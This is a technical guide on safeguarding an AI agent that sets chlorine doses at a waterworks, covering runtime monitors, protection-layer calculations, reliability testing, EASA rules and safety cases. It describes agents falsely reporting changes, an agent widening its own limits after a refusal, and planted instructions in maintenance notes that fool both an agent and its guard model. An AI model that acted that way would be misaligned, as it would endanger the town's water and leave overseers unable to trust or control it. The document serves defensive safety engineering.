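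The guard also has to keep working no matter what goes wrong with the main controller. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the safety controller and the switching decision on a separate chip, so malicious software in the main processor cannot disable them. It cites Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed industrial controllers. For the same reason, the waterworks shouldn't run its guard on the server that hosts the agent.

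*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM, sets out this approach for drones. It allows the designer to use a function not developed to aviation standards, including machine learning, if four well-assured parts surround it: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor that watches for trouble, a switch that selects who or what is in control, and a recovery function that keeps the aircraft safe. A person can serve as the recovery function, or even as the untrusted function. In ASTM's example, a ground-collision avoidance system of the type that the US Air Force has fitted to F-16s, the untrusted function is the pilot. The system lets the pilot fly until a crash into the ground is imminent, pulls the aircraft away and then returns control.

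ASTM points out that the owner can upgrade the untrusted part after certification with fewer changes to the approval, which is useful for AI retrofits. If a waterworks' supplier replaced the model, the waterworks would not have to re-examine the guard's design, but it would still have to check how often the new model triggers the guard.

According to ASTM, the design protects the system only where the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can deal with it. If M is the set of conditions that the monitors cover and R is the set that the recovery functions cover, the protected set is their overlap, M ∩ R. The designer must make sure that nobody uses the system outside that set.

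At the waterworks, the recovery function could be a fixed chlorine dose of 1.2 milligrams per litre, which the old controller can hold without the agent. This is safe on an ordinary day, but after a severe storm the river water is dirtier and uses up more chlorine, so 1.2 may be too little. The fixed dose could then no longer serve as the recovery function, and the company would have to take the agent out of service in the conditions where it might be most useful. The company could avoid this by giving the old controller a conventional formula that raises the fallback dose as the water gets dirtier.

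The designer also has to add up every delay between the first sign of trouble and the end of the recovery. If the works treats 300 cubic metres an hour, 200 cubic metres of badly dosed water enter the pipes during the 40 minutes before the analyser detects a mistake. Besides measuring the water, the company therefore needs a check on the setpoint before the controller accepts it and a way to hold back water already dosed, for instance by closing the outlet while a reservoir supplies the town.

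How long the fallback must last depends on the equipment. According to the University of York, a self-driving car may need only a few tens of seconds to pull over, while a ship may need to keep operating for several days to reach port. The waterworks has until its reservoir runs low.

A monitor that intervenes too readily also causes problems. ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching back and forth. To avoid false alarms, Uber's system in Tempe waited one second before braking, which used up most of the time left to stop. ASTM also warns against using the monitor to excuse a badly designed main function.

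### When the guard has a wrong picture of the plant

The Simplex design has become a common proposal for general-purpose AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to let the AI propose actions that a simpler controller could not work out, but the AI can carry them out only under conditions that a monitor checks continuously. When a proposed action breaks a limit, a "shield" can reject or modify that action. If the assumptions behind the AI's use no longer hold, the system switches entirely to the safe controller.

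Zheng and colleagues also point out that a guard relies on a description of the world, such as a list of the objects near a car. If the description omits a pedestrian, the guard can apply its rules perfectly and still allow a collision. They call for interfaces that give the source and certainty of each item in the description, and that report "unknown" when the evidence is poor. Their paper is mostly a research agenda, so it doesn't establish how well such interfaces would work.

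One dirty sensor could mislead a waterworks guard. If the analyser reads 1.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre when the true level is 0.3, both the agent and the guard will treat the water as safe. ASTM's answer is to compare independent measurements with the known behaviour of the system. Dosing 300 cubic metres of water an hour at 1.0 milligrams per litre uses 300 grams of chlorine an hour. If a scale under the chlorine tank shows a loss of only 100 grams an hour, something is wrong with the pump or a measurement, and the guard should stop relying on the analyser's reading. The scale costs much less than a second analyser and fails for different reasons.

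### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

CISA and its partner agencies take a similar view in their voluntary guidance for plant owners, published on December 3, 2025. They ask owners to first consider whether an established technology would meet the need.

It recommends pushing data out of the plant's network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent way in. Where data must pass to a business network, owners should prefer one-way transfers. Variant A can follow this advice fully because its agent reads a copy of the alarm list, but Variant B has to send a setpoint into the plant's network. The company can limit this inward access with a gateway that accepts one number from the agent and nothing else.

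Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance which results would trigger the switch, such as output below a performance or safety threshold. They should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI during an incident, and ask suppliers whether the product can run without a constant internet connection. If the connection fails at the waterworks, the old controller should keep dosing normally, and an alarm should alert operators that they are now choosing the dose.

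CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing both safety and delay. If an AI updates control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to determine when a person steps in.

They warn that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions because a model may be unreliable or invent plausible but false information. Variant B complies only if a separate device stops unsafe water, because without one every setpoint the agent chooses is a safety decision. With the device in place, the agent's choice of dose mainly affects cost, taste and how often the device has to act.

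### The case for giving AI more authority

Developers of robots and self-driving vehicles have good reasons to resist tight limits. Zheng and colleagues describe robots and vehicles that increasingly use models to interpret images and language and turn them into actions. No one has written a conventional program that recognises a child behind a parked car as well as a trained model can. A simple guard without this ability must either rely on the model's perception or stop the vehicle whenever it cannot rule out a hazard. Frequent unnecessary braking would make a car impractical and may cause a crash behind it.

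The alternative to AI is usually a person, whose safe performance isn't fully assured either. In ASTM's F-16 example, a trained pilot loses authority because pilots can become disoriented or lose consciousness. If an agent made fewer dangerous mistakes than the operators it replaced, insisting on human control could cause deaths. CISA's guidance is based partly on the unreliability of models available in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

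Joo and Kim's agents succeeded in most of their live runs on the air-handling plant. The fixed layer of checks probably reduced performance somewhat by refusing reasonable commands, but it was in place during those successes, so the results support using an agent within limits rather than removing the limits.

With better guards, a system can give the model more freedom without trusting it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the backup controller need not be verified in advance. In this type of design, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes, the system stores a recently computed path known to be safe. It accepts a new command only if it can find another safe path from the resulting position. Otherwise it follows the stored path. In Mehmood and colleagues'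 simulations of groups of F-16s, neural networks prevented collisions even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands.

The proof depends on predicting accurately where each aircraft will go. Engineers have good equations for the motion of an F-16, but poorer ones for how pedestrians behave or how much chlorine tomorrow's river water will consume. This suggests that an AI can have wide freedom where a trusted program can predict the worst result of the AI's next action and undo it in time. Where no program can do that, as with the sepsis patient, giving the AI more authority requires evidence about the AI itself.

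The argument for giving the AI more authority over the chlorine dose is weak. The old controller can hold a reasonable dose without AI, cheap instruments can measure the result, and a slightly better dose would bring only a modest gain.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

The company still has to decide how many safeguards are enough. Engineers in the process industries use layer of protection analysis for this. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed, and compare the result with a target.

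Of the roughly 18 wrong setpoints that the agent would enter each year, suppose two would harm people if nothing stopped them. Whether the company could demonstrate that figure is a separate problem. It plans three layers of protection:

- An operator reviews the change and misses a harmful one 10% of the time, a failure probability of 0.1.
- The old controller rejects setpoints outside a range, which the company narrows to the 0.8 to 1.6 milligrams per litre that operators normally use. The check fails with a probability of 0.1, for example because somebody widened the range during a storm and forgot to restore it.
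- A separate trip, with its own sensor and its own valve, stops unsafe water from leaving the works. It fails with a probability of 0.01.

The company's target is at most one harmful release in 10,000 years of operation, or 0.0001 a year.

| Situation | Calculation | Harmful releases a year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three layers work independently | 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 times too many |
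| The operator's review is not independent | 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 2 in 1,000 | 20 times too many |
| The agent can also alter the limit | 2 × 0.01 | 2 in 100 | 200 times too many |

Even the best case misses the target. The review is no longer independent if operators judge each change by the agent's own explanation, because the mistake that produced the bad setpoint will probably also produce a convincing reason for it. The last row describes a common arrangement in old software, where one engineering account can change both the setpoint and its limits. An agent whose change is refused could then widen the limits and try again. The risk is 100 times higher in the last row than in the first, although nothing else in the plant has changed.

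Safeguards that were good enough for people may be inadequate for an agent simply because it acts more often. Operators making two changes a day at the same error rate as the agent would enter a harmful setpoint about 0.08 times a year. The range check and the trip alone would reduce this to 8 in 100,000, which is within the target. Cutting the agent's changes from 50 a day to 10 would lower the result in the first row to 4 in 100,000 without additional equipment.

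### Checking the credits against IEC 61511

The figure for each layer is called its credit, and it is easy to claim too much. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, limits how much can be claimed. A waterworks may not be legally bound by the standard but can check its credits against it. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the related American standards committee since 1994, goes through the standard clause by clause in a podcast by his consultancy, Kenexis.

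Kenexis explains that, for the starting frequency, a company may not assume its ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Marszal considers this pessimistic for most equipment, but defends it because companies often change control systems without a formal review and people make mistakes such as leaving a control loop in manual mode. To claim a lower rate, a company has to build and test the controller as a safety system. The waterworks can use its figure of two harmful setpoints a year, which is far above the minimum. But if a future model seemed to make one harmful error in a century, the company could not simply enter 0.01 a year in the calculation.

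As a layer of protection, an ordinary control system can also reduce risk by at most a factor of ten. The company claims that full factor for the range check in the old controller. It claims a factor of 100 for the trip, so the trip has to be a safety system separate from that controller, which the company designs and tests under the standard.

The most awkward limit is on how often one scenario can rely on the same control system. Marszal's example is a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system might sound an alarm for an operator and also turn the flame down automatically. The company may claim both protections if a pump fails in the field, but only one if the control system itself stopped the flow, because the system that caused the problem is less likely to be able to correct it.

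The result for variant B depends on whether a wrong setpoint from the agent counts as a failure of the control system. Slides by Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) define the control system as covering all the arrangements for basic control, including what operators do. An agent that sets the dose in place of the operators would naturally fall under that definition. The company could then claim credit for either the range check or a review that runs through the control system, but not both. That removes one of the two credits of 0.1, so the result is 2 in 1,000, as in the second row of the table.

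The two protections must be independent of each other and of the cause, even if the agent runs on separate computers and so, as hardware, arguably resembles the failed pump. Marszal's rule of thumb is that the protections may share only the central processor, so they need separate sensors, input cards and outputs. An operator who reviews the change on the control system's screen, using the same chlorine reading as the agent, doesn't meet that test, so it is safer to design for 2 in 1,000.

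To reach the target from there, the company needs another layer that fails no more than one time in 20. Getting this from more careful operators would be hard to prove. A better choice is a separate limiter between the controller and the dosing pump, with a range that staff can change only by turning a key on the device. If it fails with a probability of 0.01, and the company drops the credit for review, the result is:

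2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00002

That is 2 in 100,000 a year, five times better than the target. Operators can still review the unusual changes, but the town's safety no longer depends on their review. Because the limiter is given a credit of 0.01, it must meet the same demanding rules as the trip. The company also has to test the limiter and the trip regularly, because a relay that last worked three years ago may have stuck since.

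Overdosing and underdosing of chlorine should be calculated separately, because stopping the dosing pump prevents an overdose but causes an underdose. A trip that only cuts power to the pump should therefore get no credit against underdosing, whereas closing the outlet protects against both. For the same reason, the limiter needs a minimum as well as a maximum.

### Common-cause failure and models that guard models

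Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities together is valid only if the layers fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one event defeats several safeguards at once. Marszal's example is two flow sensors with separate connections to the same pipe. Dirty liquid can block both connections, so the second sensor adds less protection than its own reliability suggests.

Even a rare event can account for most of the risk if it defeats two layers at once. Suppose that in 2% of cases one event, such as a false chlorine reading, makes both the operator's review and the range check fail. The reading could affect the range check if the check adjusts the permitted dose to the state of the water. This event alone would cause 2 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0004 harmful releases a year, twice the total that the company calculated by treating the layers as independent. Making either layer somewhat more reliable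 would not help much. The company would have to base the range check on different information or keep the permitted range constant.

A second language model can serve as a guard. Unlike a relay, it can read the maintenance records, follow the agent's reasoning and flag an unusual dose. Installing it takes an afternoon. But if the guard and the agent are copies of the same model, they are likely to misread the same sentence in the same way. Even models from different suppliers have probably learned from much of the same text, and they may share mistakes that their users have not yet discovered.

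The contractor's service report that misled the agent in the hazard analysis could also mislead the guard. The guard reads the report to check whether the agent had a good reason to reduce the chlorine, and it could approve the reduction because of the same instruction. An attacker who planted that instruction could address it to both models. An outage or update at a shared supplier would also affect both at once.

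Process plants often have a backup controller that takes over when the main one fails. Vendors call the pair redundant, but under IEC 61511 they do not count as independent because they share parts such as firmware and the mechanism that switches between them. If the main controller fails without detecting its own fault, the backup never takes over. Two copies of an AI model share far more than firmware, so they are not independent either.

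Suppose the guard stops 99 of 100 bad setpoints in a test. The company might then enter 0.01 in its calculation as the guard's failure probability. If the test used random errors, but half of the agent's real errors came from misleading text that also deceives the guard, the true failure probability would be about 0.5, and the guard would reduce errors about twofold instead of the calculated 100-fold.

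Ferrando (2025) warns in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that language models may also respond too slowly to monitor cars or medical robots in real time. Ferrando would let models help write rules and predict trouble, but would leave enforcement to formally specified monitors. The monitor should discard unreliable predictions from the model and apply its ordinary rules. At the waterworks, a delay of a few seconds hardly matters for a chlorine dose, so the main concern is shared mistakes.

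Bloomfield and Rushby accept AI as a guard where conventional software cannot do the checking, provided that it differs from the model it watches and is demonstrably more reliable. To increase the difference, the waterworks could use another supplier's model and give it only the sensor readings and the proposed dose, without the maintenance records or the agent's explanation. The guard would then miss some context, but text in the records could not mislead it. It should be able to block a change or call an operator, but not to approve a dose that the limiter would refuse. With those restrictions, a mistaken guard can cause delays and false alarms, and it can block an increase that the town needs. The trip therefore has to work whether or not the guard agrees, and the company should give the guard no credit in the calculation until the company has tested it on the mistakes that the agent actually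 makes.

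## Gather evidence that the AI is reliable enough

The layer-of-protection calculation for variant B assumed that the agent would produce two harmful setpoints a year, but nobody had measured that rate. If the actual rate were 20 a year, every result would be ten times worse. The company therefore needs evidence of how often the agent goes wrong. Most established methods for building trust in software start from a complete description of what the software should do, but no such description exists for a general-purpose model.

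### How conventional software earns trust

Makers of airliner software follow a standard called DO-178C. Engineers write requirements, then link each one to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, a practice called traceability. Suppose the limiter in front of the chlorine pump must reject any setpoint above 1.6 milligrams per litre. An engineer can point to the line of code that makes the comparison and to tests that try 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. An inspector can also trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves.

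The engineers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. If tests based on the requirements never run some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. At Knight Capital, this check could have drawn attention to Power Peg, because no current requirement would have led a tester to run it.

The depth of testing depends on the possible harm. Where a failure could crash the aircraft, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the limiter accepts a setpoint only when the value is in range and the key switch is locked, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

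IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets for a whole safety function. Hardware fails at random, so engineers can calculate how often a relay will stick. Software fails whenever an input triggers a mistake in its code, so for software the standard mainly prescribes how to develop it. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, doesn't produce a failure rate for software either. Evidence about how software was developed is indirect, but relying on it has a good record in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the methods (mostly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing) as elementary, slow and expensive.

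The first difficulty with a language model is writing complete requirements. The waterworks company can set some limits for its agent, such as waiting 40 minutes between changes, but it cannot write down the right dose for every combination of river water, equipment faults and maintenance notes. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, similarly told Asian and Pacific authorities that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones.

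Traceability fails because no particular number inside the model implements a particular requirement. Structural coverage is easy to achieve but means little, because the program that runs a language model does much the same arithmetic for every input. A few tests could run nearly all of its code without revealing anything about what the model has learned.

*Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) says that a safety engineer cannot trace a language model's recommendation to its source, and that this violates the traceability DO-178C requires. That stretches the standard, which concerns links between requirements, code and tests. But the missing source is still a practical problem, because it makes the recommendation slower to check.

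The company can still use conventional methods to develop everything around the model, including the gateway, the limiter and the trip. For the model itself, Bloomfield and Rushby say engineers have to fall back on black-box methods such as random testing and red teaming, which "deliver very low confidence".

### Bought-in parts without development records

Engineers often use software that someone else wrote for another purpose. The medical-device software standard, IEC 62304, calls it "software of unknown provenance" if it wasn't developed for the device or lacks adequate development records. A device maker may use such software but, depending on the possible harm, must specify what it has to do, record its exact version, review the supplier's published list of faults and consider what would happen if it failed.

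A language model fits this category well. The maker of a monitor that summarises the night's alarms can require the model to mention every serious alarm, then design the monitor to stay safe if the model omits one. The list of faults will be harder, because suppliers describe their models' general limitations, but no language model has a list of the defects in a given version and the conditions that trigger each one.

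IEC 61508 offers another route, called "proven in use", for parts with a long and well-documented record. An operating system that has run in thousands of controllers is a typical candidate. A closed model, which customers can reach only through its supplier's servers, meets few of the conditions:

| What a proven-in-use argument needs | A closed general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| A restricted and specified function | The model responds to any text. The company can restrict its use but cannot specify its behaviour. |
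| A fixed, identified version | The supplier may offer dated versions, but it can withdraw them or change the filters and software around them. |
| Earlier use in similar conditions | Many people use the model, but few of them use it to set chlorine doses. |
| A reliable record of failures | Many users never notice a wrong answer, and those who do may not report it. |

A billion conversations with a model are therefore poor evidence that it is reliable enough for a waterworks. A model with downloadable weights does better on the second condition, because the company can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it does no better on the other three.

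### The testing arithmetic

Without development records or a relevant history, the company can still test the agent. Suppose each setpoint has the same chance p of being harmful, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of seeing no harmful setpoint in n trials is:

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the highest value of p that a clean test leaves plausible. Statisticians find it by setting the chance of a clean test to 5% and solving for p. For large n, the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were above this bound, a test this long would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

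Ninety days at 50 setpoints a day gives 4,500 trials. If none is harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful setpoints is 3/4,500, or 1 in 1,500. The agent makes 18,250 changes a year, so the test supports a limit of about 12 harmful setpoints a year, whereas the calculation assumed two.

| Harmful setpoints the company wants to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
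| More than 12 a year | 4,500 | 90 days |
| More than 10 a year | 5,475 | 110 days |
| More than 2 a year | about 27,400 | 18 months |
| More than 1 in 10,000 years | about 550 million | 30,000 years |

The number of setpoints the agent changes each day doesn't affect how long a live test must run. Cutting the changes to ten a day would reduce both the yearly errors and the number of trials, so 90 days without an error would still support a limit of 12 errors a year. In a live test without errors, the upper limit on yearly errors is always three divided by the length of the test in years.

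Completing the 90 days without a harmful change gives an upper bound on how often the agent makes them, not an estimate. An agent that makes two a year would get through the 90 days without one about 61% of the time, but an agent that makes six a year would still do so 23% of the time. A single failure also makes the test much longer. After one harmful setpoint, the company needs about 43,000 trials, or more than two years, to support a bound of two a year. It can't correct the agent's instructions and keep counting the earlier trials, because the corrected agent is a different part from the one tested.

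How much of this testing is necessary depends on the safeguards. With the separate limiter fitted, 12 harmful setpoints a year would lead to about 12 harmful releases in 100,000 years, slightly above the company's target of 10. Showing that there are no more than ten harmful setpoints a year would meet the target, and would take 110 days of testing instead of 18 months.

### The limits shown in 1993

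The last row of the table is an example of a much older problem. Regulators wanted some aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement led them to ask whether anyone could show that software met it. By the same arithmetic, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years.

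In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined two possible ways to avoid excessive testing. The first is a reliability growth model, which predicts future failures from how quickly they become rarer as engineers fix faults. They found that this method still requires excessive testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the versions can outvote a faulty one. Calculating the combined reliability then depends on the versions failing independently, and they concluded that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. The same difficulty arises when one language model checks another, because their failures may not be independent.

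In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also published in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered whether engineers could combine test results with other evidence, such as good development practice. Doing so raises the reliability that engineers can justify, but not nearly enough. They also showed that if someone starts with no opinion about a program, and it then runs for a period without failing, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is about even. Ninety days without a failure would then give the waterworks about a 50% chance of 90 more.

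Testing is still useful despite these results. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore argues that where measurement is possible, a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

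Two harmful setpoints a year is about one every 4,400 hours, which is frequent enough for a company to test for. One harmful release in 10,000 years is about one every 88 million hours. No test of the agent alone could run long enough to establish that rate, however good the model.

### What breaks the sum

The 3/n rule holds only under conditions that a real trial can easily fail to meet. An annex to IEC 61508 on statistical testing lists several of them. Test inputs must occur as often as they would in real use, the trials must be independent, and the testers must be able to detect every failure.

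At a waterworks, consecutive setpoints are far from independent. In a dry week, the agent answers nearly the same question 350 times. Ninety summer days might include only two storms, and if the agent handles both correctly, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing in a storm is 78%. The agent might also misread a work order in the morning and repeat the mistake all day, which would make the whole day one trial. Ninety good days would still give a limit of 12 failures a year, but each failure would be a bad day with up to 50 harmful setpoints.

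If reviewers notice only half of the harmful setpoints, the bound doubles from 12 a year to 24. The experiments on human reviewers suggest that a company will undercount the agent's failures if it relies on ordinary approvals to count them. Conventional software can compare each setpoint with the chlorine level measured 40 minutes later and catch some of the failures that reviewers miss.

The rule fails completely against an attacker because it treats inputs as random. An attacker can try many wordings on a copy of the same model and send only the one that works. Handling a thousand harmless maintenance notes correctly is no evidence that the agent will correctly handle a note written to deceive it. The company has to rely on the limits around the agent to protect against attacks.

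The bound also applies only to the model version and instructions that were tested. The model may be updated before an 18-month trial ends, and the new version would then need its own tests.

### What benchmark scores can add

Suppliers publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. These scores help a company choose between models but are little use for measuring a rate as low as two harmful setpoints a year, which is one in about 9,100. Even a perfect score on a 500-task benchmark cannot show a failure rate below 1 in 167. A model that scores 99% fails one task in 100, and an agent with that error rate would enter a wrong setpoint every two days.

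Benchmark tasks also differ from the work the AI will do. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a test measured from the useful claim someone wants to draw from it, and say a theory must connect them. For a conventional program, an engineer can explain why passing certain tests means that no code is unreachable. Nobody has a comparable theory to explain why a score on general reasoning tasks would show that an AI will choose safe chlorine doses.

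In Joo and Kim's work at the Korean air-handling plant, the agents falsely reported changes only in the live runs, because the written tasks gave the models nothing to change. Fourteen runs are too few to establish how well the written scores predict live performance, but they show that a live test can reveal a kind of failure that the written one could not.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that competence at tasks is no longer sufficient evidence for agents whose decisions have physical consequences. It proposes checking assurance methods against real deployment incidents as well as benchmarks. This is sensible, but while incident reports describe failures in detail, they rarely include how often the same agent worked correctly, so they can't supply a failure rate.

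### Replaying the works' own records

The waterworks can test the agent on years of its own readings, doses, alarms and maintenance notes, which are better than a public benchmark. Engineers can feed these to the agent in order, hiding what happened next, and record the dose it would have chosen. At one decision every 29 minutes, ten years of records would give about 182,500 decisions, and the replay might take only days.

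The company should set aside some of the records while it writes the agent's instructions, since otherwise it will adjust the instructions to suit the test. If it sets aside three years and the agent chooses no harmful setpoint in them, the upper bound is one harmful setpoint a year, which is lower than an 18-month live trial could establish. If those years include 18 storms and the agent handles them all, the upper bound on its chance of failing in a storm falls from 78% to 15%. Because a model's answers vary, engineers should also replay each storm several times to measure how consistent the agent is, but the repeats don't count as new storms.

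The numbers make this evidence look stronger than it is. The records only show how the water responded to the operator's dose, so engineers have to simulate the effect of the agent's dose. The simulation is least accurate after storms. The records also leave out phone calls and anything else that operators knew but did not write down, and the river may have changed since the records were made. Nobody who wrote those notes expected an AI to act on them, so the records contain few, if any, deliberate attacks.

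### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent receives live data and proposes setpoints, but none of them reaches the controller. This exposes it to current river conditions and network faults, and to technicians' latest notes. Operators continue to set the dose and should not see the proposals, because they might start to follow them.

Judging 4,500 proposals at five minutes each would take 375 hours. Reviewers could instead examine every proposal that differs from the operator's dose by more than a set amount, and a random sample of the others, since the agent and the operator can both be wrong even when their doses are similar. Reviewers should judge the two doses without knowing which came from the agent.

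Shadow running can't test how variant B's agent responds to the effects of its own decisions, because the agent's proposals never change the water. The hazard analysis found that an agent unaware of the 40-minute delay could make the chlorine level swing up and down. In a shadow trial, each proposal might look reasonable by itself, and the swings would never appear. Engineers can look for them by connecting the agent to a simulator that includes the delay before they let the agent control the real pump.

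### Fault injection and staged authority

Some dangerous situations are too rare to wait for, so engineers create them on a test copy of the system, a method called fault injection. For variant B, they could freeze the analyser's reading, cut the connection halfway through a command, swap the units in a report or plant an instruction in a maintenance note. They could also have an operator change the dose just before the agent does.

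The results do not belong in the 3/n calculation for ordinary operation, because the engineers chose unusually difficult cases. But they are useful for narrower questions. If the agent ignores all of 300 varied notes with planted instructions, the 3/n bound on its failure rate for notes of that kind is 1%. If it follows three of them, the company knows it will have to rely on the limiter and the trip to stop such attacks. The same tests should cover the safeguards, because a wrong setpoint is more serious if the limiter fails to reject it.

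The last form of evidence comes from giving the agent real authority in stages. The company could start with changes of at most 0.05 milligrams per litre, on weekdays, with an operator watching. Later stages could add larger changes, then nights, then storms. The company should decide in advance how long each stage lasts and which failures send the agent back to an earlier one. Otherwise a manager under pressure to show savings may call a short, quiet period a success.

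A month without a harmful setpoint supports an upper limit of only about 36 harmful setpoints a year, and only for the kinds of change that the stage allowed, since small steps don't show how the agent will use larger ones. A month is therefore long enough for steps too small to hurt anyone, but not for control of the full range.

Variant A needs much less evidence. In its planned four-week trial, the agent would write about 336 drafts. If supervisors found no bad ones, the upper bound would be about 39 bad drafts a year. The company could reasonably accept that because most bad drafts do little harm, but it should count missed repairs separately.

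### EASA's approach

EASA has been working on evidence for learned systems for several years. It proposed "learning assurance" to give grounds for believing that a model trained on sample data will perform adequately on data it has not seen (Aviation Today, 2021). Aerospace engineers usually draw their development process as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's version adds a second V for data and training, making a W.

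EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of such a system. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, engineers instead define the conditions in which the AI may operate, and use this definition in place of the missing traceability. For variant B, the conditions might be that the river water is no dirtier than a set limit, the analyser is working and no pipes are being disinfected. Outside these conditions, the old controller would take over. Testers also use the definition to determine which conditions their trials must represent.

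In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, and two established kinds of machine learning. EASA plans to add generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The proposal would at first limit how critical an AI's function can be. It would also prohibit safety-related systems from learning while in service, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers would train the model offline, introduce updates through a controlled process and monitor its performance in use.

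The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter approach. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work and warned against rules that might give an AI even limited operational authority. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period had closed by September 2026 but EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to specific areas of aviation.

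The concept paper that EASA (2026) released for comment in June goes further than the proposed rules but is not binding. It adds more AI techniques and "advanced automation", in which a person may be absent during the operation. According to the summary, the paper covers language models and allows off-the-shelf ones, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. It also allows developers to gather service experience through "shadow operations". An AI that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for one level less assurance, unless its failure would be catastrophic.

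Variant A would count as assistance under EASA's classification. Variant B would count as cooperation if operators actually supervised the changes, and as advanced automation if they did not. In both cases, the November proposal would not yet cover variant B's language model, and the concept paper would allow the model only in a function with limited consequences. The company could bring variant B closer to meeting that condition by relying on the limiter and the trip for safety.

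EASA treats AI tools used by aviation organisations differently from AI that operates in service. In its September paper, EASA says a tool may need no qualification (formal evidence that the tool itself is reliable) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. DO-178C already applies the same principle to conventional development tools.

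Full verification is a demanding condition. The limiter does not fully verify the agent's output, because it checks that a setpoint is within range but not that the dose is right for today's water. A supervisor who reads variant A's drafts without looking at the original alarms does not fully verify the output either, because they would not notice a missing draft.

Following the principle, engineers could instead use a model to help write a conventional chlorine-dosing formula, which they would then review, trace to its requirements and test like any other program. The old controller would run the formula without the model. The engineers would verify one fixed program instead of 18,250 setpoints a year, but the formula could not take a technician's note into account.

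## Write the safety case and have it independently judged

By now the waterworks company has a hazard analysis, a set of limits, a risk calculation and some test results for variant B, in which the agent changes the chlorine dose. None of these alone gives good grounds for believing the town's water will be safe. A safety case combines them into one argument, which people who did not build the system can try to find flaws in.

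The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins et al., *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Regulators set the goals, and the companies that knew the equipment had to show how they met those goals.

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide a safety case into requirements, evidence, argument and context. For the limiter in front of the chlorine pump, the requirement might be that no setpoint above 1.6 milligrams per litre gets through. The evidence could be a test in which the limiter rejected 500 excessive setpoints. The argument has to show that those 500 resemble the ones the agent might send. The context includes the test's assumptions, such as that the key switch was locked.

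Safety cases often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A reader of such a case can't tell why the tests support the claim, and so can't dispute it.

### Extend an existing safety case

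If the works already has a safety case, the company can keep the parts that the agent does not affect. Kelly and McDermid divide the update into two phases. In the damage phase, engineers mark with a cross each requirement, piece of evidence or assumption that the change may invalidate, then follow the links to every claim that relied on it. In the recovery phase, they repair the argument and check whether the repair has damaged anything else.

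Suppose the evidence in the 1990s case for the claim that the chlorine setpoint always suits the water is the operators' training records. Variant B crosses out those records because an agent will now choose the setpoint. The claim about the setpoint loses its support, and so does the top claim that the water is safe to drink. The pressure tests on the chlorine tank are unaffected.

The company might repair the old safety case by adding the automatic trip, which closes the outlet when the chlorine level is wrong. But the old case probably also claims that the town will not run short of water, and a valve that can close by itself puts that claim in doubt. The engineers then have to revise the case again, perhaps adding evidence that the reservoir can supply the town through the longest likely closure.

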